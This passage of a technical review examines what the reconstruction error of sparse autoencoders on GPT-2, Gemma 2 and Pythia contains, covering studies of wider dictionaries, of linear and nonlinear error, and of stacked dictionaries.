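The reconstruction latents are often more specific than the latents they resemble, and some resemble several. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which favours compounds like the one for Python code in the previous section. For example, a single latent for "blue square" can replace separate latents for the colour and the shape. To look for such compounds in GPT-2, they trained another SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent SAE. It split the direction of an "Albert Einstein" latent into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. With about four parts per latent, it explained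 55% of the variance in the directions. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. A wider dictionary therefore adds both missing features and compounds.

Bussmann and Leask also tried keeping only the new latents. They started with the 768-latent SAE, added the latents from each larger SAE that were unlike any already present, and retrained the decoder. The result resembles a stack, except that every latent comes from an SAE trained on whole activations. With 40,214 latents, it reconstructed better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But its L0 was much higher, because it lacked the compound latents that reduce the number of active latents. A version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, compared with about 44 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288. Bussmann and Leask concede that a weaker sparsity penalty would also have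 lowered the error and raised L0, but they argue that their latents may be easier to interpret because the encoder directions are unchanged.

### Latents spent on curved features

Some extra latents may refine one common feature while rarer features stay in the error. This can happen when the common feature has more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, form a circle in GPT-2's activations. Researchers call a curved or multi-dimensional feature a feature manifold.

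Four latents pointing along the positive and negative axes can reconstruct any point on a circle of radius 1, but the point at 45° needs two of them at strengths of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41. A latent pointing directly at that point would need a strength of only 1, so adding one lowers the L1 penalty. The same argument then applies to the points in between. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) call this use of extra latents tiling. They trained SAEs on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly through dozens of latents.

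To work out when tiling would crowd out rare features, they treat training as an allocation of $N$ latents among features. The loss from a feature is its frequency times the loss per occurrence, so the next latent goes wherever it reduces that product most. If every feature is a single direction, each needs one latent, and a wider SAE simply works down the list from common to rare. If features are manifolds, the outcome depends on two rates. The frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

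$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents learns only five times as many features.

A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold whose reconstruction error fell slowly as more latents covered it, and all the other features were single directions. Only about 3 million of the 100 million latents learned separate features, and the rest tiled the manifold. A second dictionary might have the same problem, because the common manifold would still contribute a small error to many inputs, and tiling it further could again reduce the total error more than learning a rare feature.

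Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this tiling happens in real models, and their experiments give some reason to doubt it. On hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre, some SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. When the points varied in distance from the centre, as a feature does when its intensity varies, the gains stopped at about two latents per dimension. Tiling should also produce tightly packed directions, so they looked for these in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Gemma 2. Few latents had a neighbour in nearly the same direction. In the one SAE they examined closely, the 10 to 100 or so latents with a very close neighbour were paired with dead latents.

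### What an optimal dictionary can leave in its error

The studies so far compare trained dictionaries or count latents. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, instead derives what must be true of the error if the dictionary is optimal. The loss is the one from the shrinkage example, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus $2\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths, with directions of length 1 and no negative strengths. There is no encoder, and each input gets the strengths that minimize this loss.

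Suppose the dictionary misses a feature, which forms one principal direction $u$ of the error and has strength $s$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the dictionary is locally optimal, so that no small change lowers the loss, every latent $i$ must satisfy

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}(s_{\min} - \mu) \;\le\; -\,d_i \cdot u \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}(s_{\max} - \mu)$$

Here $d_i \cdot u$ is the cosine similarity between the directions of latent $i$ and the missing feature. The values $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest strengths of the missing feature on inputs where latent $i$ is inactive. Making latent $i$ follow the missing feature a little would improve the reconstruction but also increase the L1 penalty. If the missing feature varies a lot while the latent is inactive, the extra penalty outweighs the improvement.

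For example, let $\lambda = 1$ and let the missing feature appear on 1% of inputs with strength 5, independently of latent $i$. Then $\mu = 0.05$ and $\sigma^2 \approx 0.25$, and the condition allows any cosine similarity up to about 0.20. If the dictionary has no spare latent for the feature and none of its existing latents points in a similar direction, a feature five times as strong as $\lambda$ can therefore stay in the error indefinitely, which makes it a good target for a second dictionary.

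Suppose the dictionary has a latent for "dog" and the missing feature is "labrador". Whenever the dog latent is inactive there is no labrador, so $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are both zero. The permitted range for the cosine similarity then shrinks to a single value, 0.20 with the numbers above. At any other value, even if the two directions are perpendicular, the loss falls when the dog latent takes in some of the labrador direction. This is a general form of the mixing in the code and Python example, and here too a second dictionary would probably find the contrast between labradors and other dogs instead of the labrador direction itself.

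A looser hierarchy causes less trouble. If "yellow" reaches full strength only during "daytime" but also occurs weakly at night, it can stay in the error unless its direction is roughly opposite to the daytime latent's.

Dorrell's other condition concerns adding latents to the dictionary. No new latent can lower the loss if every error vector satisfies

$$\|e(x)\| \le \lambda$$

A short calculation shows why. Giving a new latent with direction $w$ a strength of $t$ on some input changes the loss there by

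$$t^2 - 2t\,(w \cdot e) + 2\lambda t$$

Since $w$ has length 1, $w \cdot e$ is at most $\|e\|$. If $\|e\|$ is no greater than $\lambda$, the change cannot be negative. If $\|e\|$ is greater, a latent pointing along $e$ with strength $\|e\| - \lambda$ lowers the loss by $(\|e\| - \lambda)^2$. Dorrell also shows that a locally optimal dictionary that meets this condition is globally optimal, so no dictionary of any width has a lower loss.

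### When a second stage has something to learn

Dorrell does not discuss stacks, but we can infer that the calculation also applies to them. If the second stage has the same $\lambda$ and no bias, the same trade-off applies to each error vector. If no error is longer than $\lambda$, activating any second-stage latent would raise the loss, so the best second stage is inactive. If some error is longer, a latent pointing along it lowers the loss. With ideal strengths, the second stage is inactive exactly when adding latents to the first dictionary would not help either.

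Even when a second stage becomes active, it may not have found a missing feature. Suppose the first dictionary has correct latents for two perpendicular features, both present with strength 5, and $\lambda = 1$. Shrinkage gives each latent a strength of 4 and leaves the error (1, 1). The second stage cannot lower the loss by copying either direction, because the error along each is only 1. But the whole error has length 1.41, so a latent with the new direction (0.71, 0.71) and strength 0.41 lowers the loss by 0.17. This latent is active when the two features occur together, and someone reading its top examples could give it a sensible explanation, even though the first dictionary had already captured both features.

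The effect grows with the number of active latents. With three perpendicular features, the compound has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, which counts as novel under the 0.7 threshold. With 40 active latents, shrinkage alone would leave an error more than six times as long as $\lambda$. An ordinary L1 dictionary is therefore unlikely to meet the condition for silence, even if it contains every feature.

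A wide enough dictionary meets the condition, but not in a useful way. Dorrell shows that with unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary needs only one active latent per input. That latent points from the bias straight at the input, so inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same line from the bias. Any input further than $\lambda$ from the bias then has an error of length exactly $\lambda$, all due to shrinkage. This is the L1 counterpart of the infinitely wide TopK SAE that Gao and colleagues dismissed as uninteresting.

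Weakening the second stage's penalty makes its results even harder to interpret. As with the weak feature in the shrinkage example, the second dictionary may learn a feature only because activations are penalized less. Retraining the first dictionary with the weaker penalty might have produced the same feature, so a comparison with a wide dictionary should use the same penalty or the same total L0.

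In a toy experiment in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the effect of widening the dictionary depended on the L1 penalty. The networks had 64 hidden neurons and learned a task whose design limits the number of meaningful features. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the number of neurons. At 0.01 it kept rising at every size, which the paper attributes to the SAE splitting single features into spurious parts. At 10 the SAE found no features.

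### Ideal dictionaries and trained ones

All of Dorrell's conditions assume an L1 penalty and the best possible strengths. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs use a different loss and make a different trade-off, and a real encoder only approximates the best strengths. The condition on missing features is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

In theory, the error along an active latent's direction should equal $\lambda$ at an optimum, and real L1 SAEs come close to this. For an SAE with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small, Dorrell calculated a typical $\lambda$ of 2.32 from the training settings and measured a median error of 2.38 along the latents' directions. Dorrell also checked the 50 largest directions of the error against the condition on missing features. On the kind of web text used for training, SAEs of every width from 768 to 24,576 latents met the condition comfortably. On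 computer code, the violations were borderline in the largest SAE but clear in the smallest, where they involved 18 latents. The violations came from latents that responded mainly to whitespace in code, and they indicate structure in the error that a dictionary trained on code could have captured.

Experiments on synthetic data, where the true features are known, give more reason for caution. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 preregistered training runs with 256 features, some of them nested, as "labrador" is within "dog". Theory predicted that nesting would force SAEs to merge such pairs into one latent. By the preregistered definition, this never happened, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. But the SAEs had learned hardly any individual features. Across all the runs, only 0.42% of the possible matches between latents and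 features occurred, so the absence of merging is weak evidence about what a better-trained SAE would do. The reconstruction error was still close to the lowest achievable, with about ten times as many latents active as features present.

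## Second dictionaries trained on two parts of the error in Gemma 2

Engels and colleagues studied the error of SAEs trained on language model activations. They split the error into the part that a linear map of the activation can predict and the part it can't, then trained a new SAE on each. They released a preprint in October 2024 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2025.

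### Splitting the error with a regression

The split comes from ordinary least squares. For a given SAE, the regression finds the matrix $B$ and vector $c$ that best predict the error from the activation:

$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx + c}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{r(x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

In the toy model of the first section, the dictionary reconstructs the first coordinate and misses the second, so the activation (3, −1) leaves the error (0, −1). A matrix that sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second predicts every error exactly, so all of the error is linear.

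Conversely, a latent with a threshold can produce nonlinear error from a feature that the dictionary already contains. Suppose a feature has strength 0, 1 or 2 equally often, and its latent has the right direction but becomes active only above 1.5. The errors along that direction are then 0, 1 and 0. No linear function of the feature's strength predicts these errors better than their average does, so all the variation in the error is nonlinear.

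Engels and colleagues applied the regression to Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, and to Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from Llama Scope, a similar public set. They ran each model on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

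The linear map accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector ($R^2$), depending on the SAE. $R^2$ was lower for SAEs with more latents and for those with a higher L0.

These percentages are averages over the entries of the vector, and Shi and colleagues point out that such an average can differ from the share of the total variance that the map predicts. For example, suppose a vector has two entries, one with a variance of 9 and an $R^2$ of 0.9, and the other with a variance of 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.1. The average $R^2$ is 0.5, but the map predicts 8.2 of the total variance of 10, or 82%.

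Shrinkage alone does not explain the linear error. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, and an error that is a fixed fraction of the activation is perfectly linear. But if the regression only undid this shrinkage, the predicted error would have a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation, and Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

The 10% difference in length could arise without shrinkage. If an error is perpendicular to the reconstruction and holds 19% of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction is 10% shorter than the activation, and the error has a cosine similarity of 0.44 with the activation. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) calculated the best overall rescaling for Gemma Scope reconstructions at layer 20 and found that they needed almost no rescaling.

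The length of an SAE's error, which measures how badly the SAE reconstructs an activation, is easier to predict from that activation than the error vector itself. For most SAEs, a linear function of the activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, although this share was low in the first few layers and fell steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, did much worse outside the first few layers.

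### Nonlinear error in wider dictionaries

Engels and colleagues measured the nonlinear error as an FVU by adding the linear prediction to the SAE's reconstruction and calculating the FVU of the sum. At a fixed L0, this FVU was roughly constant across dictionary widths in the two middle layers they examined most closely, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In some other layers, it declined slightly as width increased. Raising L0 also lowered it.

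For the SAEs at layer 20 with an L0 near 60, they fitted a constant of 0.122 to the nonlinear error and the following curve to the total FVU, where $W$ is the number of latents:

$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

The second term shrinks as the dictionary widens. They treat it as the contribution of absent features, meaning features that the SAE has not yet learned. They reason that these must belong to the linear error, because it is the only part that shrinks. The formulas give the following breakdown:

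| Latents | Total FVU | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| No limit | 0.186 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

On this account, absent features make up 40% of the total error of the smallest dictionary and about two thirds of its linear error, which would leave many features for a second dictionary to learn. But the calculation counts every gain from extra width as coming from new features, whereas in GPT-2 only about half of the gain from doubling a dictionary's size came from new information. The last row is also an extrapolation from seven dictionaries, none wider than about a million latents.

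A dominant direction could distort these figures too. Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounted for 70% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. If that were true here and the SAE reconstructed the direction almost perfectly, an FVU of 0.311 would be 1.04 over the other directions, which is worse than always predicting the mean. The dominant direction was therefore probably weaker in this data, perhaps because Engels and colleagues had dropped the early tokens.

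The same pattern appears on individual tokens. A large SAE usually has large errors on the same tokens as a small SAE, so multiplying the small SAE's squared error by a constant predicts the large SAE's squared error quite well. As the dictionary widens, the linear error on a typical token shrinks and the nonlinear error stays about the same. Adding the size of the small SAE's nonlinear error as a second predictor slightly reduced the unexplained variance, by up to 5%.

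### Three possible sources of the error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues propose a model of the activation. It is a sum of features $y_i$ with strengths $w_i$, few of them present at a time, plus a dense component $D(x)$ that no low-dimensional subspace contains. An SAE with $m$ latents learns the $m$ most common features, but imperfectly, as $\hat{y}_i$ with strengths $\hat{w}_i$. The error then has three parts:

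$$e(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{D(x)}_{\text{dense}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced by the SAE}}$$

The dense component could be noise or features that the model doesn't represent as directions. The introduced error covers every distortion of a feature the SAE has learned, including the threshold effect above and the latent from the second section that mixed code with Python. The preprint presents this model of the error in its main text, while the published version moves it to an appendix and calls it a hypothesis.

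The linear regression separates these parts only under two assumptions. The first is that the absent features and the dense component lie in a subspace perpendicular to the learned features, so a linear map can extract them completely. The second is that no linear map can predict any of the introduced error. Under both assumptions, the nonlinear error is exactly the introduced error, and in the table above, 0.064 would be the dense component and 0.122 the introduced error.

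Both assumptions can fail. When absent features overlap with learned ones, a linear map extracts them only partly, and the rest counts as nonlinear error. Some introduced error can also be linear, as uniform shrinkage would be, and the regression would then assign it to the dense component. Engels and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and describe their size estimates as uncertain.

The predictable length of the error is some evidence that it contains features. Suppose two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, have fixed strengths of 3 and 2 whenever they are present. The inner product of the activation with $3f_1 + 2f_2$ is 9 for the first alone, 4 for the second alone and 13 for both. These values equal the squared lengths of the activations. The squared length of Gaussian noise centred on zero can't be predicted this way, because $x$ and $-x$ have the same length but opposite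 inner products with any vector.

Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear or whole error. Engels and colleagues take this as a sign that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features. But the length is also harder to predict when features overlap or vary in strength, so the difference could come from those properties instead.

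They also tested the method on data where they controlled each source of error. They took the reconstructions $x' = \hat{x}$ from an SAE with 16,000 latents and treated these as the activations, because each one is a sum of known directions. They then ran $x'$ through the same SAE with some latents removed, to simulate absent features. Gaussian noise added to $x'$ stood in for the dense component, and noise added to the SAE's output stood in for introduced error. The regression's estimates followed the amounts of noise closely:

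| Noise added to | Correlation with estimated dense component | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| The activation $x'$ | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| The SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

This check is easier than the real problem because the noise in the SAE's output was independent of the activation, so no regression could have predicted it. The error that a real SAE introduces is a function of the activation, and the assumption that this function has no linear part is uncertain.

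A second synthetic test failed. Engels and colleagues built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 present at a time, and simulated an SAE by keeping some directions exactly and omitting the others. They added no noise, so all of the error came from the omitted directions and the nonlinear error should have been zero. Instead it rose and then fell as they omitted more directions, peaking in the middle.

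The shape makes sense because there is no error to predict when every feature is kept, and when every feature is removed the error is the activation itself, which a linear map copies perfectly. In between, the map has to separate the absent features from the learned ones, which it cannot do when they overlap. Absent features alone can therefore produce nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues respond that random vectors have proved a poor substitute for real features in other experiments. That may be right, but the two tests also differ in crowding. The random data had 25 directions per dimension, while the successful test had about 4.6. If Gemma 2 represents far more features than a dictionary of 16,000 latents contains, the more crowded test could be the more realistic one.

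### Training an SAE on each part

For the central experiment, Engels and colleagues used the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They chose it because its linear and nonlinear errors had about the same average length, so the two new SAEs would have targets of similar size. They froze this SAE, calculated both parts of its error, and trained one new SAE on each part until the loss stopped improving, which took about 100 million tokens.

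The SAE trained on linear error left about 54% of its target's variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left about 59%. The researchers had expected the linear error to be easier to fit because it should contain more true features. The results differed in that direction, but only slightly.

In the fits above, the linear error accounts for about 19% of the activation's variance, so an SAE that explains 46% of the linear error recovers around 9% of the activation's variance. That is a considerable amount, but it requires extra active latents, and the experiment did not compare the result against a wide dictionary with the same total L0.

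The FVU of 0.54 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A linear map can concentrate variance in a few directions, which makes its output easier to fit whether or not it contains features. Training a third SAE on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the linear error would have shown how much of the fit comes from concentrated variance alone.

Engels and colleagues then compared automated interpretability scores for the latents. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and, as the judge, predicted whether a latent would be active in new contexts. They scored 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, with 120 contexts per latent. The latent was inactive in 50 of these contexts. The other 70 included seven from each of ten bands of activation strength, so the test also covered weak activations, which explanations based on the strongest examples often miss.

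Latents trained on linear error scored about five percentage points higher across all ten bands. The paper treats this as better evidence than the FVU, because the linear error should also contain the dense component, which would make it harder to fit. One weakness of scoring the bands separately is that a broad explanation makes the judge answer "active" more often, which raises the score in every band but causes more mistakes on the 50 inactive contexts. Those contexts therefore matter as much as the bands for judging whether an explanation is specific.

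The 95% confidence intervals around these scores cover variation between latents, but not between training runs or first-stage SAEs. The comparison used one first-stage SAE at one layer. Repeating it with several random seeds would show whether a five-point gap is larger than the difference in score between two SAEs trained on the same target.

The small size of the gap matters more for the question of stacking. If the nonlinear error were mostly distortion, one might expect its latents to be much harder to explain. A difference of about five points suggests that either the nonlinear error also contains a good deal of structure that people can name, or the score is not very sensitive to whether a latent matches a feature of the model.

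### Adding each part back to the model

Engels and colleagues also inserted the SAE's reconstruction plus one part of the error into the model, and measured how much of the rise in cross-entropy loss each part removed. If the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction alone 3.2 and the loss with the linear error added 3.1, the linear error recovers 50%. (This percentage uses the damage done by the SAE as its denominator, so it is much more sensitive than the loss recovered described in the first section.)

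Each part of the error recovered about as much loss as its size would predict, whether size was measured by the part's average length relative to the whole error or by the share of the missing variance it restored. The linear error may have recovered slightly more than expected, according to the preprint. The nonlinear error therefore also contributes to the added loss, and a method that dealt only with linear error would leave much of it in place.

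But this does not mean the nonlinear error contains features, because restoring part of an activation brings it closer to what the later layers normally receive, which could lower the loss whatever that part encodes. Engels and colleagues describe the same difficulty in earlier work, where the estimated damage from SAE error depended heavily on the kind of change it was compared with. Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raised the loss more than a random change of the same length did. Later studies found that this gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations.

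If the nonlinear error comes from distortion, choosing the latents' strengths better might remove it. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search procedure called gradient pursuit, which reduced the total error but barely changed the nonlinear part. If the three-part model is right, most of the distortion must come from the learned directions or from the limit on how many latents can be active.

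### Known features in the linear error

Linear predictability is weaker evidence for absent features than it may seem. Shi and colleagues stress that a predictable error need not consist of interpretable features, and the algebra gives a specific reason for doubt. Apart from a constant, the linear error is $Bx$. If the activation is a sum of features, then

$$Bx = \sum_i w_i\,(B y_i) + B\,D(x)$$

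Every feature in the activation, whether or not the first SAE has learned it, also appears in the linear error with the same strength but with direction $By_i$ instead of $y_i$, unless $B$ maps $y_i$ to zero. The regression tends to make $B$ remove features that the SAE reconstructs well, but $B$ cannot remove them all. The first SAE has about 16,000 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so they almost certainly span the whole space. If $B$ mapped all of them to zero, the linear error would be zero for every activation.

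A small example shows the consequence. As in the first section, let two features share one dimension. Feature A moves the activation to 1 and feature B moves it to −1. Each is present on 1% of inputs, and they never occur together. The first SAE has a perfect latent for A and none for B. The regression then predicts an error of about half the activation:

| Feature present | Activation | Error | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
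|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An SAE trained on the linear error would learn separate latents for A and B, although the first SAE already reconstructs A perfectly. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error would need only one latent, active whenever either feature is present. The latents for the linear error would be easier to explain, as in the experiment, even though B, the feature missing from the first SAE, contributes equally to both parts. An SAE trained on the whole error would learn only B.

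The example is extreme, because overlaps in a real model are usually smaller and involve many features at once. But it shows that the split can create both effects the experiment measured, by putting known features back into the linear error and blending different features in the nonlinear error.

The simplest control would be to keep the first SAE's activation strengths fixed, fit new directions to the linear error by least squares, and calculate the FVU. If it were close to 0.54, the new SAE would have achieved little that the old latents could not. If it were much higher, the new latents would have to respond to something the old ones do not.

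Comparing individual latents could then identify the copies. Because $B$ changes the first dictionary's directions $d_i$, the comparison should be between each new latent's direction and the mapped directions $Bd_i$. It should also check whether the old and new latents are active on the same tokens, since a latent for landmarks that reappears with a new direction would still be active on landmarks.

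Latents that appear new should also be compared with those in a wider dictionary. Gemma Scope has SAEs with up to about a million latents at the same layer. If a new latent represents a feature missing from the original dictionary, it should often match a latent in one of these wider SAEs that has no counterpart among the original 16,000. Such matches would be much stronger evidence than a higher interpretability score, because a copy of a known feature can also be easy to explain.

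Linear error shrinks in wider dictionaries, which suggests that some of it comes from absent features. Copies of known features cannot fully explain the shrinkage, because adding more copies would not improve the reconstruction so much. The linear error is therefore probably a mixture of absent features and copies of known ones. We cannot infer the proportions from the five-point difference in scores.

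### Later tests of the split

O'Neill and colleagues repeated the regression but did not train SAEs on the two parts of the error. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers and compared them with Gemma Scope at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The medical SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20 percentage points more variance. Their error vectors, and the lengths of those vectors, were also less linearly predictable.

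We would expect this if much of Gemma Scope's linear error on medical text came from medical features that a general dictionary had not learned. Some latents in the medical SAEs support this reading, such as one for infectious mononucleosis and one for hair cells in the ear.

The result for nonlinear error is more puzzling, because O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear but also report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs. This measure is a share of the activation's variance, so a higher value means that the nonlinear error itself was larger, not just that it made up more of a smaller total. The nonlinear error at a given layer therefore depends on the dictionary's training. O'Neill and colleagues also raised the target L0 with width, from 20 to about 650, so their comparison is not a test of whether nonlinear error stays constant at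 a fixed L0.

*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, by Deng, Jin and colleagues, is also relevant to the dense component. They trained SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B alongside a linear module limited to 24 dimensions. With the module, up to 84% fewer latents were active on a large share of inputs. Removing what the module had captured multiplied the model's cross-entropy by 7.5, compared with 2.8 for removing the 24 directions of highest variance.

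So activations contain a dense component that matters to the model. But this component fits in 24 dimensions, whereas the dense term in the three-part model by definition does not fit in any low-dimensional subspace. Ordinary SAEs also represent much of this component through latents that are active on many inputs. The result is a good reason to represent some structure with a linear module instead of a sparse dictionary, but it does not confirm that the same structure makes up the error.

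It is also unclear which part of the error matters in circuits. The post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines how Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb form in phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Replacing the SAE errors with those from a prompt that required the other verb form made the model favour that form. The errors therefore contain information about the prompt and do more than keep the activation close to its usual range.

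A reader of the post asked whether the linear or the nonlinear error was responsible, which had not been tested. The reader suggested that the linear error might contain features that span several dimensions but add little length to the activation. An SAE would have to use several latents to represent such a feature, and this would reduce its loss only slightly. A second dictionary might find the feature more easily, because the first dictionary has already removed the larger features that compete for latents.

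Nobody appears to have repeated the training of separate SAEs on linear and nonlinear error. A September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues still relies on the original figures of 0.54 and 0.59. Gadgil and colleagues have since trained SAEs on the whole error, which avoids reintroducing known features through the regression.

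## Eight stacked dictionaries compared with one wide dictionary

Gadgil and colleagues built stacks of eight SAEs and compared them with a wide SAE at the same L0, which Engels and colleagues had not done for their second dictionaries. The first version of Gadgil and colleagues' paper compared the stacks only with a single SAE and an average of independently trained SAEs. They added the wide SAE in the version at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They conclude that stacking gives better reconstructions than the wide SAE and more consistent latents across training runs.

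### Design of the comparison

The main experiments use three language models, each with a different type of SAE. GELU-1L is a very small model with one layer.

| Model | Entries in the activation | SAE type | Latents per stage | Latents in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 512 | ReLU with L1 penalty | 16,384 | 131,072 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 768 | TopK, 128 active | 16,128 | 129,024 |
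| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 2,304 | JumpReLU | 16,128 | 129,024 |

For each model, the settings were chosen to make a single SAE, the base SAE, explain about 90% of the variance. All eight stages then used those settings. Training used 800 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and testing used another 7 million tokens. The whole experiment was repeated five times.

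The wide SAE has as many latents as the whole stack, and its target L0 is the L0 the stack achieved. A further baseline averages the outputs of eight base SAEs that differ only in their initial weights.

On Pythia-160M, the design sets the L0 because each of the eight stages allows 128 active latents, so the stack allows 1,024. With ReLU and JumpReLU, L0 depends on training, and the paper reports the wide SAEs' target L0 but not the L0 they reached. A wide SAE whose L0 ended up below the target would reconstruct worse for that reason alone.

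### Reconstruction

The stack explained the most variance in all three models:

| Explained variance | Base SAE | Average of eight | Wide SAE | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.875 | 0.895 | 0.946 | 0.961 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.906 | 0.929 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.920 | 0.974 | 0.948 | 0.995 |

The wide SAE's squared error was 1.4 times the stack's on GELU-1L, 5 times on Pythia-160M and 10 times on Gemma.

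The Pythia-160M figures provide almost no information about features, because the stack can use more active latents than the activation has entries. For example, an SAE could have two latents for each of the 768 entries, one for positive values and one for negative, without learning anything. With 128 active latents, it reconstructs the 128 entries largest in magnitude exactly. A second copy, applied to the error, reconstructs the next 128. Six copies applied this way reconstruct any activation exactly.

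The same 1,536 latents would also let a single wide SAE reconstruct its input perfectly if it allowed 1,024 active latents. The wide SAE that was actually trained had 129,024 latents and explained 98.7% of the variance. If it was allowed all 1,024 active latents, it had more than enough capacity, so its remaining error is a failure of training.

This example also shows that the reconstruction guarantee that Gadgil and colleagues prove does not imply meaningful latents, because a stack of meaningless latents with zero error satisfies both of its assumptions. The first assumption is that the error on a new activation exceeds the average training error by at most a constant. The second is that the training error falls below another constant as the number of stages grows. The sum of the two constants then bounds the error of the average reconstruction over training runs.

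On Gemma and GELU-1L, part of the stack's advantage could come from encoding in eight steps. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proves that the error of a matching pursuit SAE, which reuses one dictionary, shrinks at every step as long as the dictionary can express some of the remaining error. Gadgil and colleagues did not test reusing one dictionary, so their results do not separate the effect of new directions from that of repeated encoding.

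### Error that depends on the initial weights

The averaged SAEs were only a baseline, but they reveal something about the error itself. Let $B$ be the part of the squared error that remains after averaging over infinitely many training runs, and $V$ the part that varies with the initial weights. Then

$$\text{error of one SAE} = B + V, \qquad \text{error of an average of eight} = B + \tfrac{V}{8}$$

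On Gemma, the squared error was 717 for one SAE and 234 for the average, which gives $V \approx 551$. About 77% of the base SAE's error therefore depends on its initial weights. The same calculation gives 29% for Pythia-160M and 18% for GELU-1L.

Some of this variable error may come from features that one run learns and another misses. The rest may come from inaccurate feature strengths and directions, which partly cancel in the average. Either way, a second stage trained on one Gemma SAE's error would have had a quite different target if the first stage had started from other weights.

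### Whether the wide SAE was trained as well as the small ones

On Gemma, the average of eight small SAEs explained more variance than the trained wide SAE, 0.974 against 0.948. This is suspicious, because an average of eight JumpReLU SAEs is itself a wide JumpReLU SAE whose decoder directions are divided by eight. The average had half the squared error of the trained wide SAE, although it had more active latents than the trained one was supposed to have.

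Gadgil and colleagues considered matching the wide SAE's L0 to that of the averaged SAEs, but found this impractical even with a very small sparsity coefficient. One possible reason is that many of the wide SAE's latents were dead, though they do not report how many were. Shi and colleagues explain that once a latent stops being active, it has little opportunity to learn.

The loss recovered is also surprisingly low for the wide SAEs. On Gemma, the wide SAE recovered 97.8% of the cross-entropy loss, the same as the base SAE, which has an eighth as many latents. On Pythia-160M, the wide SAE's squared error was 87% lower than the base SAE's, but it recovered only 97.8% of the loss, compared with 97.7% for the base SAE. The stack recovered 100.0% on both models.

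Too little training could explain some of this. The wide SAE was apparently trained on the same 800 million tokens as each small one. If the scaling rule that Gao and colleagues found on GPT-4 held here, an SAE eight times as wide would need almost four times as many tokens. Training the stack also used more computation overall. On one H100 GPU, training on Gemma took 11 hours for the base SAE, 60 for the wide SAE and 125 for the stack. On the other two models, the stack took about 1.7 times as long as the wide SAE.

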